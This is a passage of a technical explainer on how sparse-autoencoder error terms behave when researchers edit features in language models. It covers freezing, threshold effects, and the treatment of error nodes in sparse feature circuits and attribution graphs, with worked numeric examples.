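| 0 | clean run | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | edited run | 4 | 1 | 4 |
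| 0 | edited run | 2 | 0 | 2 |

With the neuron, the total effect is −3, but the direct and indirect effects are −2 each and add up to −4, because either route alone lowers the output from 3 to 1 and the output can't go below 0. Pearl's relation still holds. Undoing the edit through the error term alone raises the output from 0 to 1, and subtracting that increase from the direct effect gives −2 − 1 = −3.

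The cap is more misleading because the total effect is −2 but both separate effects are zero. Either route alone is enough to keep the output at the cap. A researcher who only froze the later error term would conclude that the upstream feature has no effect, and one who tested the error term alone would find no effect either. Probabilities behave similarly when one candidate for the next token has a probability close to 1, which is one reason to use differences between log probabilities as the metric.

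The parts add up to the whole effect if the routes are switched on one after the other. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) calls the effect of a set of routes measured from the untreated state "pure", and pairs it with the "total" effect of the remaining routes. For the neuron that subtracts 3, letting the error term change first lowers the output from 3 to 1, and then letting the feature's route follow lowers it from 1 to 0. The error term therefore gets −2 and the feature's route gets −1. Reversing the order swaps these values. Nothing in the network favors either order, so a researcher who reports the error term's share of the effect has to say how they assigned the part that depends on both routes.

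### Effects along longer routes

When there are several later layers, a researcher may want to study one chain of effects. For example, an upstream feature might change the error term at layer 5, which changes a feature at layer 6, which changes the output. Freezing can't isolate this chain, because the error term at layer 5 and the feature at layer 6 both have to change.

Pearl's definition of a path-specific effect sets the inputs to each step of the computation separately, so the same variable can have its edited value for one step and its clean value for another. Each step receives edited values from the steps that the chosen path connects to it, and clean values from all the others.

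For the chain through layers 5 and 6, with SAEs on the residual stream at both layers, the procedure is:

1. Make the upstream edit, run the network to layer 5, and store the new error term there.
2. Rebuild the activation at layer 5 from the clean coefficients and the new error term, run layer 6, and store the chosen feature's new coefficient.
3. Rebuild the activation at layer 6 from that coefficient, the clean coefficients of all other features and the clean error term, and run the rest of the network.

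The final output minus the clean output is the effect along this route alone. The natural direct effect is the special case where the chosen routes are all those that avoid the mediator, and the natural indirect effect is the case where they are all those that pass through it.

Pearl notes that path-specific effects are much harder to estimate from ordinary data than direct and indirect effects. In a network, measuring them only takes extra runs, but the number of routes grows quickly. If a route can pass through either the features or the error term at each of three later layers, there are eight kinds of route, even before separating individual features.

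### How the error term absorbs a change

How much freezing removes depends on how the later SAE divides the change that reaches it. Let $x$ be the later activation in the clean run, with coefficients $c_i$ and error term $e$, and mark the values in the edited run with a prime. Then

$$x = \sum_i c_i d_i + b + e, \qquad x' = \sum_i c_i' d_i + b + e'$$

Subtracting the first equation from the second removes the bias:

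$$\Delta x = \sum_i \Delta c_i\, d_i + \Delta e$$

The change in the activation, $\Delta x$, equals the decoded change in the coefficients plus the change in the error term, $\Delta e$. This holds for every SAE and every edit. The network determines $\Delta x$, and the SAE only splits it into these two parts. Freezing sets $\Delta e$ to zero and passes on the full decoded change, even if it is much smaller or larger than $\Delta x$ or points in a different direction.

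If the edit doesn't change which features are active, the division is simple. Each active feature's coefficient changes by $w_i \cdot \Delta x$, where $w_i$ is its encoder row, so

$$\Delta e = \Delta x - \sum_{i\ \text{active}} (w_i \cdot \Delta x)\, d_i$$

The error term contains whatever the active features don't reconstruct. This includes any change in a direction those features don't cover, as in the two-route example, and part of a change along a feature's own direction if the encoder underestimates the change.

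#### Thresholds

The division becomes much more uneven when a feature switches on or off. Suppose an activation has a single coordinate, and a JumpReLU SAE has one feature that reads it exactly, with a threshold of 1. The activation is 1.05 in the clean run, and an upstream edit lowers it to 0.95.

| | Clean run | Edited run | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 1.05 | 0.95 | −0.10 |
| Decoded coefficient | 1.05 | 0 | −1.05 |
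| Error term | 0 | 0.95 | +0.95 |

The activation falls only from 1.05 to 0.95, but this puts it below the threshold, so the feature turns off and the reconstruction is 0. If the error term is recomputed, it becomes 0.95, and the later layers receive 0.95. If it is frozen at zero, they receive 0, so a change of −0.10 becomes a change of −1.05.

The same thing happens when the activation rises. If it goes from 0.95 to 1.05, the feature turns on with a coefficient of 1.05, but the frozen error term still contains 0.95. The later layers receive 2.00, which counts nearly the whole activation twice.

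Making the edit smaller doesn't help if the feature still crosses the threshold. If an activation falls below the threshold by going from 1.001 to 0.999, it changes by only −0.002, but freezing the error term turns this into a change of −1.001, about 500 times as large.

A ReLU encoder has no such jump. If the activation falls from 0.05 to −0.05, the coefficient falls from 0.05 to 0 and the error term from 0 to −0.05. Freezing the error term at 0 therefore gives a change of −0.05, half of the true change. In one dimension, with a feature whose coefficient equals the activation whenever the activation is positive, freezing under ReLU can understate a change but not exaggerate it.

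TopK encoders also jump, usually in two features at once, because one feature drops out when another enters. Suppose a TopK SAE has one feature for each coordinate of a two-dimensional activation and keeps only the larger. If the activation is $(1.02, 1.00)$, the SAE keeps the first feature, and the error term is $(0, 1.00)$. An edit then raises the second coordinate to 1.04, so the SAE keeps the second feature instead. The true change is $(0, 0.04)$, but the decoded change is $(-1.02, 1.04)$, which is about 36 times as long. With the error term frozen, the later layers receive $(0, 2.04)$ instead of the intended $(1.02, 1.04)$.

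Li proves a general version of this for TopK SAEs. When one feature replaces another, the decoded change of the pair is at least as long as the cutoff times the distance between the two directions, minus a term proportional to the largest change in any feature's score. The subtracted term shrinks as the edit gets smaller, but the product of the cutoff and the distance does not. Since $\Delta x$ is the sum of the whole decoded change and $\Delta e$, the length of $\Delta e$ must be at least the length of the whole decoded change minus the length of $\Delta x$. These swaps are common in practice. Li found that zeroing a single feature usually changes which features the next layer's SAE selects.

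Freezing a later error term can make an effect look too large or too small. The effect may shrink because part of it normally passes through the error term, or it may grow only because a feature crossed a threshold.

### Residual-stream errors and component errors

The consequences of freezing also depend on which activation the SAE describes. After a transformer layer, the residual stream is

$$r_{\text{after}} = r_{\text{before}} + a + m$$

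where $a$ is the attention output and $m$ the MLP output. The term $r_{\text{before}}$ reaches the next layer unchanged, along what engineers call the skip connection.

If the SAE reconstructs the residual stream, its error term contains everything in the stream that its features don't capture. Freezing it blocks any part of the edit's effect outside those features, whether attention and the MLP have just computed it or the edit had already written it into the stream. At one token position, the residual stream is the only path to later layers, so the effect has to pass through this SAE's features or through other positions, which it can reach by attention. If the researcher freezes the error terms at every position of that layer, the effect can pass only through the features.

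If the SAE reconstructs the MLP output, its error term is only part of $m$. Freezing the error term stops that part from responding to the edit but does not freeze $r_{\text{before}}$ or $a$. The edited vector still reaches every later layer through the skip connection. The same is true of an SAE on the attention output and of a transcoder.

The two-route example already contains a skip connection. The stream $(2, 1)$ passes through unchanged and the MLP adds $(0, 1)$, half of the first coordinate written into the second. Suppose the dictionary for the MLP output has no feature for this vector, so that all of it is error. Suppose also that a larger upstream SAE has a second feature, along the second axis, with a coefficient of 1. Zeroing each upstream feature in turn then changes the output as follows:

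| Later error term | Zero the first-axis feature | Zero the second-axis feature |
|---|---|---|
| Recomputed | −4 | −2 |
| Frozen in the MLP output | −2 | −2 |
| Frozen in the residual stream | −2 | 0 |

The MLP doesn't respond to the second-axis feature, so the effect of deleting that feature passes only through the skip connection, and freezing the MLP's error term changes nothing. Freezing the residual stream's error term erases the effect, because the later SAE has no feature along the second axis and the frozen error term restores the deleted value.

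Real models carry much of the information at one layer forward to later layers. In *ReSAE*, Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026) fitted a linear map plus a constant from the residual stream at one layer to the stream several layers later, in Pythia-1.4B and Gemma-2-9B. The map explained a large share of the later layer's variance, and in Gemma the share shrank as the layers moved further apart. The map captures some simple transformations as well as copying, but a later SAE has to represent all of this information again or leave it in its error term.

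Marks and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia-70M, replaced one activation at a time with its reconstruction, and measured the rise in the model's prediction loss. Their results suggest how much more the model's predictions depend on the residual-stream errors than on other errors.

| SAEs on | Variance explained | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| Attention outputs | 83–92% | 0.01–0.05 |
| MLP outputs | 85–99% | 0.06–0.15 |
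| Residual stream after each layer | 85–96% | 0.24–0.58 |

The SAEs leave out similar shares of the variance, but dropping the residual-stream errors hurts performance far more. The experiment drops the error terms instead of freezing them, so it measures how much the model relies on them, not how much an edit changes them. But if the model relies heavily on an error term, an edit that changes it can have a large effect.

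### Freezing at many layers

A researcher who describes the whole network in terms of features may freeze the error terms at every layer after the edit. If each of $n$ later layers has an SAE on its residual stream, an effect can pass through either the features or the error term at each layer, so there are $2^n$ kinds of path. Freezing all the error terms leaves only the kind that passes through the features at every layer.

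Freezing the error terms at later layers can remove much of an edit's effect, even with good SAEs. Suppose at each layer the features carry 80% of the incoming change and the error term carries the rest in the same direction. With every error term frozen, the change after ten layers is $0.8^{10} \approx 11\%$ of what it would otherwise have been.

Freezing MLP errors does less damage than freezing residual-stream errors, because the skip connection still carries the change forward. Suppose each MLP adds a tenth of the current change to the stream, and the dictionary for its output captures 80% of that contribution. The change then grows by a factor of 1.10 per layer if the error terms are recomputed and 1.08 if they are frozen. After ten layers, the change with frozen errors is still about 83% as large as with recomputed ones. Real changes spread over many directions and MLPs respond much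 less evenly, but the difference between freezing MLP and residual-stream errors comes from the skip connection, not these particular numbers.

When a frozen error term exaggerates the change at one layer, the next layer receives an activation too far from the clean one. This can push more of that next layer's features across their thresholds, so the exaggeration may instead grow from layer to layer.

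Li tested a two-layer prediction that left out the change in the middle error term. Li estimated how the coefficients at the next layer would change, decoded that change into an activation, and used it to estimate the coefficients one layer further on. The median error, relative to the size of the true change, was 0.884 or 0.999, depending on the method. Predicting no change would have scored 1. Carrying the full activation change through both layers, with no SAE in the middle, reduced the error to 0.053. Both approaches use derivatives, so neither is exact, but the gap implies that most of the information about the third layer was lost with the middle error term.

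Ameisen and colleagues compared a local replacement model with the network it imitates. In the replacement model, transcoders replace the MLPs, and the MLP error terms, attention patterns and normalization factors stay at their values from the clean run. The researchers disturbed both models in the same way and measured how similarly their activations changed. One layer later, the two changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction, and the differences grew considerably over further layers. These differences can't all be attributed to the frozen errors, because the transcoders may respond to a disturbance differently from the MLPs, and the researchers suspect that the fixed normalization distorts the size of the changes. Editing features in the original network also requires choosing which layers may respond, and the researchers' two methods, constrained and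 iterative patching, differ in that choice.

Freezing the error terms one layer at a time and adding up the results can count the same effect twice. Suppose a single route passes through the error terms at both layer 5 and layer 6 and carries an effect of −1. Freezing either error term, or both, blocks that route. Adding the results of freezing each one separately gives −2, but the error terms together carry only −1.

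Poduval and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they dropped error terms at four layers of Pythia-1.4B. Replacing all four activations with SAE reconstructions at once raised prediction loss by much less than the sum of the four separate rises, especially for SAEs with few active features. Either overlapping routes or a loss that levels off once the model is predicting badly would produce this. They then trained each later SAE only on the part of the activation that a linear map from the previous selected layer couldn't predict. With at least 80 active features, the joint rise in loss came much closer to the sum. These SAEs explained less of the activation's variance than ordinary ones (78–86% against 82–90%), but with 160 or more active features, the model predicted text better with all four replacements in place than it did with ordinary SAEs.

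## Sparse feature circuits: error terms that respond to edits

A circuit is a small part of a network that accounts for one behavior. Researchers draw it as a graph whose nodes are pieces of the network and whose edges show which pieces influence which. In early circuits, the nodes were attention heads, MLPs or neurons. Marks and colleagues (2024, revised 2025) used SAE features instead, and gave every error term its own node so that effects the features miss would still appear in the graph. To estimate a feature's effect, they hold the error term of the same SAE fixed and let all later error terms change. They do this by changing how the software computes gradients.

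### Splicing SAEs into the network

Wherever the network has an SAE, Marks and colleagues replace the activation with the sum of its reconstruction and error term. The network's output stays the same, but the coefficients and the error term become separate variables that a researcher can overwrite or differentiate with respect to.

Sparse Feature Circuits splices 19 SAEs into Pythia-70M. Each of the six layers has three, for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream, and the last is for the embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens before the first layer. Each token position therefore has 19 error nodes and about 620,000 feature nodes, most of them zero on any given prompt. A feature node is a single number, while an error node is a vector of 512 numbers. For the larger Gemma-2-2B, the paper uses public JumpReLU SAEs on the same three kinds of layer activation,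 but none for the embeddings.

### Estimating the effect of a node

A node's effect is the change in the output metric when the node takes its value from a second prompt. For an error node, that value is the second prompt's error term at the same layer and position. If there is no second prompt, the node is set to zero, which for an error node removes the error term at that layer and position. Marks and colleagues used this zeroing variant for thousands of behaviors they found automatically, such as continuing a numbered list.

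Measuring every effect directly would take a separate run for each node. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, introduced a shortcut that treats the network as locally linear. It needs one run on each prompt and one backward pass, which computes the gradient of the metric with respect to every value inside the network. The estimate for a node $a$ is

$$\nabla_a m \,\big|_{a_{\text{clean}}} \cdot (a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}})$$

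This multiplies two numbers for a feature and takes the dot product of two vectors for an error node, so the whole error term gets a single score.

The shortcut fails where the gradient changes along the way. Integrated gradients, a slower method, averages the gradient over $N = 10$ points between the two values:

$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{\alpha} \nabla_a m \,\big|_{\alpha a_{\text{clean}} + (1-\alpha) a_{\text{patch}}} \cdot (a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}}), \qquad \alpha \in \left\{0, \tfrac{1}{N}, \dots, \tfrac{N-1}{N}\right\}$$

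In the two-route example of the previous section, an upstream feature with coefficient $c$ gives the output $2c + 2$ if the later error term responds. If that output then passes through the neuron that subtracts 3 and returns zero for negative results, zeroing the feature from $c = 2$ lowers the neuron's output by 3. Attribution patching uses the slope at $c = 2$, which is 2, and predicts a drop of 4. Integrated gradients samples the slope at ten points from 0 to 1.8, in steps of 0.2. The slope is zero at three of them and 2 at the rest, so the predicted drop is 2.8. If the neuron is replaced by a cap of 4 on the output, the slope at $c = 2$ is zero, so attribution patching predicts no drop and misses the feature.

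Marks and colleagues compared attribution patching and integrated gradients estimates with exact effects on 30 prompts, for both features and error terms. Attribution patching was generally accurate but underestimated effects in the first MLP and the early residual stream. Integrated gradients was much more accurate there, so they used it for their circuits. It takes more compute because nodes that depend on one another need separate passes, although a single set of passes can handle all the nodes of one SAE.

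For attribution patching, the scores within one SAE add up. The changes in the features and the change in the error term sum to the change in the activation, so

$$\nabla_x m \cdot \Delta x = \sum_i \Delta c_i\, (\nabla_x m \cdot d_i) + \nabla_x m \cdot \Delta \varepsilon$$

The last term is the error node's share of the estimated effect at that place. It can be misleading if a feature crosses its threshold between the two prompts. In the previous section's JumpReLU example, the activation fell by 0.10, the decoded coefficient fell by 1.05 and the error term rose by 0.95. If the metric has a gradient of 1, the feature scores −1.05 and the error node +0.95. Both look important, but their combined effect is only −0.10. Such jumps occur in the JumpReLU SAEs for Gemma-2-2B but not in the ReLU SAEs for Pythia-70M.

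### The stop-gradient and the pass-through gradient

Let $x_{\text{in}}$ be the activation that reaches an SAE and $x_{\text{out}}$ the one that leaves it after splicing. Written out in code, the splice is

$$x_{\text{out}} = \hat{x} + (x_{\text{in}} - \hat{x})$$

Software that differentiates this line gives every feature a gradient of zero, because the error term cancels any change in the reconstruction. Marks and colleagues prevent this with a stop-gradient on the error term:

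$$x_{\text{out}} = \hat{x} + \text{stopgrad}(x_{\text{in}} - \hat{x})$$

This freezes the error term with respect to the features of its own SAE, and their gradients become correct.

The stop-gradient also creates a problem for nodes in earlier layers, because it freezes an error term downstream of them. Their influence has to pass through this SAE, and while its error term is constant, only the part that the encoder turns into features gets through.

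The pass-through gradient removes that side effect. During the backward pass, the software copies the gradient at the output of the splice directly to its input:

$$\nabla_{x_{\text{in}}} m \leftarrow \nabla_{x_{\text{out}}} m$$

Copying the gradient is exact because a reconstruction and its recomputed error term always add up to the activation. Any change in $x_{\text{in}}$ therefore produces the same change in $x_{\text{out}}$.

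In the linear two-route example, zeroing the upstream feature changes the actual network's output by −4, and half of that change passes through the later error term.

| Gradient computation | Slope for the upstream feature | Estimated effect of zeroing it |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 0 | 0 |
| Stop-gradients only | 1 | −2 |
| Stop-gradients and pass-through gradients | 2 | −4 |

The estimate is the natural direct effect with stop-gradients alone and the total effect with both adjustments. The same-layer error term stays frozen, while later error terms respond to the edit.

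"Later" refers to the order of computation, so a later SAE can be in the same transformer layer. If a researcher changes a feature in an MLP output, the error term of the residual stream after that MLP changes too, but the attention output of that layer does not, because Pythia models compute attention and the MLP in parallel from the same input.

Marks and colleagues also describe an equivalent calculation that they did not use. One can run the original network without any splicing, compute the gradient $\nabla_x m$ at each activation, and get the node gradients from

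$$\nabla_{c_i} m = \nabla_x m \cdot d_i, \qquad \nabla_{\varepsilon} m = \nabla_x m$$

These formulas include no other SAE, so replacing every later SAE with a much worse one would not affect a feature's estimated effect, although it would change how the circuit divides that effect among later nodes.

### Edges into error nodes

An edge shows how much of one node's effect passes directly to another. Let $s$ be the earlier node, $t$ the later one and $M$ the set of nodes between them. Marks and colleagues define the weight of the edge by an experiment with two steps:

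1. Give $s$ its value from the second prompt, hold every node in $M$ at its clean value, and compute the resulting value of $t$.
2. Put that value of $t$ into the clean run, let everything after $t$ respond, and measure the change in the metric.

This is a path-specific effect, and computing it means freezing some later error terms. For example, a residual-stream feature can affect the residual stream one layer later through attention, the MLP, or the skip connection. The direct edge between the two streams is meant to capture only the skip connection, so the researcher holds the attention and MLP nodes constant, including their error nodes, which have their own edges.

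As with nodes, the researchers estimate the weight from gradients:

$$\nabla_t m \cdot \nabla_{s,\,\text{stop}(M)}\, t \cdot (s_{\text{patch}} - s_{\text{clean}})$$

The middle factor is the derivative of $t$ with respect to $s$ with every node in $M$ treated as a constant. In the 2024 version, Marks and colleagues instead computed the full derivative between neighboring residual streams and subtracted the parts that passed through attention and the MLP.

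An error node $t$ in Pythia-70M has 512 components, so differentiating them one by one would take 512 backward passes. Computing the edge weight requires the gradient of only one weighted sum of those components, so two passes are enough. The first pass computes $\nabla_t m$, whose entries are then held fixed as the weights. The second differentiates the weighted sum with respect to the earlier nodes.

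In the two-route example, the upstream error term is $(0, 1)$ and the later one is $(0, 2)$. Setting nodes to zero gives the following edge weights.

| From | To the later feature | To the later error node | Effect of the upstream node |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream feature | −2 | −2 | −4 |
| Upstream error node | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Effect of the later node | −2 | −4 | |

The edges in each row add up to the total effect of an upstream node, and the edges in each column add up to the total effect of a downstream node. In a nonlinear network, the exact effects may not add up this way. Without error nodes, the graph would have only one edge here, with a weight of −2, even though the whole output of 6 depends on these nodes.

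To get a circuit small enough to read, the researchers average the scores over prompts and keep only nodes and edges whose scores exceed chosen thresholds in absolute value.

### Tests on verb agreement

Marks and colleagues tested circuits on four kinds of sentence in which the verb must agree with its subject, from simple ones ("The parents") to ones with a distracting noun between the subject and verb ("The secretaries near the cars"). They paired each prompt with another that differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural. They built the circuits on one set of pairs and evaluated them on another.

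#### Faithfulness

To see how much of the behavior a circuit $C$ reproduces, they set every node outside it to its average value at that token position and measured the metric, $m(C)$. Faithfulness compares this with the full model $M$ and with the empty circuit $\varnothing$, in which every node takes its average value:

$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

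If the metric is 3.0 for the full model, 0.2 for the empty circuit and 1.6 for the circuit, the faithfulness is $1.4 / 2.8 = 0.5$. The scores cover only the last two thirds of each circuit, because early nodes mostly respond to particular words and the evaluation sentences used different words.

In Pythia-70M, feature circuits with fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, while neuron circuits needed about 1,500 neurons to account for half. In Gemma-2-2B, the figures were about 500 nodes and 50,000 neurons. Marks and colleagues point out that error nodes make this comparison unfair. A single error node in Pythia-70M contains 512 numbers, about a third of the number of neurons in the 1,500-neuron circuit.

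They therefore repeated the test without error nodes. Removing all of them, including those in the residual stream, severely disrupted the model and limited how faithful a circuit could become, however many features it included. Removing only the attention and MLP error nodes did less harm. This fits their measurements on ordinary text, where dropping the residual-stream error terms also raised prediction loss the most. Neither result shows that the residual-stream error terms contain information about singular and plural, because removing a large vector from the residual stream could damage almost any prediction.

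Faithfulness scores also depend on how the researcher ablates the rest of the network. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* reports very different scores for the same circuit depending on whether one ablates the nodes or the edges outside it. Replacing the ablated activations with average values instead of values from other prompts greatly raised the score of one edge-level circuit. Faithfulness scores from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

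#### Completeness

A circuit may reproduce a behavior that the rest of the network can also produce without it. To check for this, Marks and colleagues ablated the circuit and measured the faithfulness of the remaining network, which should be close to zero if the behavior depends on the circuit. Ablating only a few nodes of a feature circuit eliminated the model's performance on the task, even when they left every error term in place. They had to ablate hundreds of neurons in Pythia-70M and thousands in Gemma-2-2B to get the same result.

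So the model couldn't do the task without a few important features, even with the error terms and the remaining features in place. It also did poorly when it had the features but not the residual-stream error terms.

#### Error nodes that stay in the circuit

Ablating nodes changes the activations at later layers, so the error nodes that a circuit keeps could either retain their clean values or take new ones. Marks and colleagues don't explicitly say which happens, but they describe running the model with the nodes outside the circuit ablated, which suggests that the model recomputes the remaining error terms. The pass-through gradient doesn't answer the question, because it is used to estimate effects, not in this ablation test.

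Freezing the error term instead of recomputing it can completely change a circuit's measured faithfulness. In the two-route example, consider a circuit that consists of only the later error node, with all other nodes set to zero. The full model outputs 6 and the empty circuit outputs 0. If the error term keeps its clean value of $(0, 2)$, the circuit outputs 4 and has a faithfulness of 0.67. If the network recomputes the error term, it becomes $(0, 0)$ because both upstream nodes are zero, and the faithfulness is 0. The scores differ because a frozen error node can supply the results of earlier computation that the circuit doesn't contain.

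Freezing the error terms would strengthen the evidence from the completeness test. The error terms would keep their clean values, including any information about the subject of the sentence, so the model would have failed despite having that information. If the model recomputed them, ablating an early feature could also have erased the information from later error terms.

### Editing a classifier

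Marks and colleagues also used circuits to change what a model does. They trained a classifier on top of Pythia-70M to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, but all the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women. Gender therefore predicted the label as well as profession did, and the classifier mostly relied on gender. The researchers built the classifier's circuit, read through its 67 features, and zeroed the 55 they judged irrelevant to profession. They then tested the classifier on biographies in which gender and profession were unrelated.

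| Classifier | Accuracy for profession | Accuracy for gender |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% |
| After zeroing 55 features | 88.5% | 54.0% |
| After also retraining the final classification step | 93.1% | 52.0% |

The procedure removes only features, so information about gender in the error terms could have survived. The classifier was retrained on the original biased data, which would have rewarded it for using any that remained, yet its accuracy for gender stayed close to the 50% expected by chance. This is some evidence that any gender information left in the error terms was harder to use than the information about profession.

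In Gemma-2-2B, zeroing 43 of 46 features lowered gender accuracy from 81.9% to 51.5% but raised profession accuracy only from 67.7% to 76.0%. Retraining raised profession accuracy to 95.0%.

### Later feature circuits

Training an SAE for every attention output, MLP output and residual stream takes a lot of compute in a large model. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B*, a post from January 2025, places SAEs only in the residual stream and only at intervals. It learns a mask that keeps some features and removes the rest, instead of scoring features with gradients. One of the resulting circuits reaches 95% faithfulness with fewer than 20 features, a count that doesn't include error terms. If a test of this kind leaves the residual-stream error terms in the run, they supply thousands of further numbers, so how impressive a low feature count is depends on how the test treats them.

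Some work from 2026 leaves error terms out of the graph. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, record the features at two layers over many prompts and use a regression to predict the later coefficients from the earlier ones:

$$\min_{A}\; \lVert Z_{\text{later}} - A^{\top} Z_{\text{earlier}} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert A \rVert_1$$

Here each $Z$ is a table of coefficients across prompts, and $A$ contains the strength of every connection between an earlier and a later feature. The penalty $\lambda$ sets most connections to zero. The method uses only recorded activations, with no edits or backward passes, so it takes much less compute than estimating effects.

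Omitting the error terms changes what a connection between features means. If a later feature depends on something in the earlier error term, the regression either leaves that dependence unexplained or attributes it to an earlier feature that tends to occur with it. An effect that passes through an error term between the two layers can still appear as a direct connection between the features on either side. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that SAE reconstruction error violates the assumptions under which a regression could identify causes. They aim to find which features depend on which, without estimating the causal effect of each connection. Their method matched the accuracy of intervention-based methods on 16 synthetic tasks and one real one, but those tests used ordinary model components, which have no error terms, so they don't show how much the feature graphs lose by omitting error terms.

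Li and Subramani avoid the problem by working mainly with attention heads, MLPs and neurons. They asked whether circuits for the same task use the same parts on different prompts, and whether circuits for different tasks differ. In circuits of attention heads and MLPs, typically 88.6% of the parts found on one prompt were among those that recurred on at least half the prompts. But ablating the circuit for one task hurt other tasks about as much as its own. Neuron circuits were more specific to their tasks, but only about 4% of their neurons recurred this way. Preliminary evidence suggests that feature circuits aren't both consistent across prompts and specific to their tasks either. Error nodes might make a feature circuit less specific, since each one covers everything an SAE misses at one place, much as an MLP node covers everything the MLP does.

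### When an error node carries the effect

The score of a node in a sparse feature circuit estimates its total effect, whether the node is a feature or an error term. Researchers can work out what a feature represents by looking at the text that activates it, but they can't do this for an error term, because it has no coefficient and no single direction to label. Human raters gave the features in the verb-agreement circuits an average of 62.3 out of 100 for interpretability, against 32.6 for randomly chosen neurons.

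Marks and colleagues studied how Pythia-70M handles sentences such as "The girl that the teacher sees", where the next verb must agree with "girl" rather than "teacher". They set the threshold high enough to label every feature by hand, which left a circuit of 86 nodes with a faithfulness of 0.21. Some features detected whether the subject was singular or plural, others marked the start and end of the clause between subject and verb, and others promoted a verb form. The researchers assigned error nodes to these groups by their position in the network or their connection to labeled features, so the grouping is a guess about what each error node does. They left ambiguous ones outside any group.

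An error node can be important even if its score is low. Suppose the gradient of the metric is $(1, 2)$ and the error term changes by $(-2, 1)$ between the two prompts. The change in the first coordinate lowers the metric by 2 and the change in the second raises it by 2, so the node scores zero and is dropped from the circuit. If two separate features had these effects, each would have its own score and both would stay in the circuit.

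In the 2024 version, Marks and colleagues noted that circuits built with better SAEs generally attributed less of the total effect to error nodes, and suggested using this share to measure SAE quality. The edges of an existing circuit partly substitute for an explanation. In the two-route example, they show that the upstream feature sends half of its effect through the later error node, but not that the layer copies half of the feature's value into the second coordinate. To find that out, a researcher would need to examine the error vector or train an SAE with a feature in that direction.

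## Attribution graphs: error terms held constant

An attribution graph traces how a language model arrived at its next token on a single prompt. Like a sparse feature circuit, it has nodes for features and error terms, but its error terms are constants. Ameisen and colleagues, who published the method in March 2025, freeze every error term at its clean-run value so that they can write each feature's input as an exact sum. The graph therefore describes a modified copy of the network that matches the original exactly on the prompt but can respond differently to an edit.

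### The local replacement model

Ameisen and colleagues build the copy in two stages. The first is the replacement model, in which a cross-layer transcoder supplies every MLP's output and all error terms are dropped. Attention and normalization work as usual. Each missing error distorts the residual stream that later features take as input, so mistakes can build up from layer to layer. With the largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. To exclude easy cases, the researchers tested only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence.

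The second stage fits the model to one prompt. The researchers run the original network, record its error terms, and add each one to the transcoder's output as a constant vector. There is one error node for every layer and token position, as Shi and colleagues note. The 18-layer model has MLPs in 17 of its layers, so a ten-token prompt gives 170 error nodes. The researchers also fix the attention patterns and the normalization denominators at their values from that run. The attention patterns are the weights that determine how much each position takes from the others, and the normalization denominators are the numbers by which the model divides the residual stream to control its scale. The researchers call the result the local replacement model.

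On the unedited prompt, every activation and output of the local replacement model equals the original model's. This match doesn't measure the transcoder's quality, because adding the error terms back would produce it even with a useless transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and can diverge from it further away.

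### Why a feature's inputs add up

A feature reads the residual stream, which is the sum of the token's embedding and everything the earlier layers have written. In the local replacement model, each MLP output is itself a sum of feature contributions and a constant error vector. An attention head with a fixed pattern only moves vectors between positions and multiplies them by fixed matrices, and normalization with a fixed denominator only divides by a constant. Every step from one feature's output to another's input is therefore linear. Apart from any fixed biases, the encoder score of a target feature $t$ is

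$$h_t = \sum_s A_{s \to t}$$

where $s$ runs over all earlier tokens, features and error terms that can reach $t$. The edge weights from features and from error terms are

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell} w_t \cdot J_{\ell}\, d_s^{\ell}, \qquad A_{\varepsilon \to t} = w_t \cdot J\,\varepsilon$$

Here $a_s$ is the source feature's coefficient, $d_s^{\ell}$ is the direction it writes at layer $\ell$, and $w_t$ is the target's encoder row. The matrix $J$ maps a vector from where it enters the residual stream to where the target reads it. It includes every path through skip connections and attention heads but excludes paths through other MLPs. Influence that passes through other features appears as a chain of edges, so a single edge measures one kind of path-specific effect.

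Suppose a JumpReLU feature has a threshold of 1 and receives 0.4 from a token, 0.9 from one feature, −0.2 from another and 0.2 from an error node. Its score is the sum, 1.3, which is above the threshold, so its coefficient is also 1.3. If a researcher removes the 0.9 input, the score falls to 0.4 and the feature turns off. Its coefficient therefore falls by 1.3, more than the edge weight of 0.9. After the edit, the sum of the remaining inputs still gives the exact score but no longer gives the coefficient. The standard graph keeps the clean run's set of active features, whereas Li's margin graph selects them again after an edit.

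### Error nodes without inputs

Edges in an attribution graph end at features and output tokens, never at error nodes. The graph holds error terms constant, so their derivatives with respect to all earlier nodes are zero. Anyone tracing an influence backwards therefore has to stop at an error node. In a sparse feature circuit, error nodes do receive edges, which at least show where their contents came from.

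In the skip-connection version of the two-route example, the graph has three edges to the output, each with a weight of 2. They come from the upstream feature, the upstream error term, and the MLP's error term, which is the MLP's whole output of $(0, 1)$. The weights correctly add up to 6.

| | Output |
|---|---|
| Clean run | 6 |
| Upstream feature set to zero, in the local replacement model | 4 |
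| Upstream feature set to zero, in the original network | 2 |

When the upstream feature is removed, the original MLP stops adding $(0, 1)$, but the local replacement model keeps adding it because the vector is now a constant. The attribution graph therefore assigns half of the feature's effect to an error node with no incoming edges.

### Completeness and replacement scores

To measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes, Ameisen and colleagues first take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. If $A$ now stands for the table of rescaled edges, then

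$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

gives the total influence of each node on every other. The first term counts direct edges, the second counts paths of two edges, and so on.

The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that can be traced back through features to the prompt's tokens. The rest starts at error nodes. The completeness score is the average share of each node's direct input that doesn't come from error nodes, with more weight on nodes that influence the output more.

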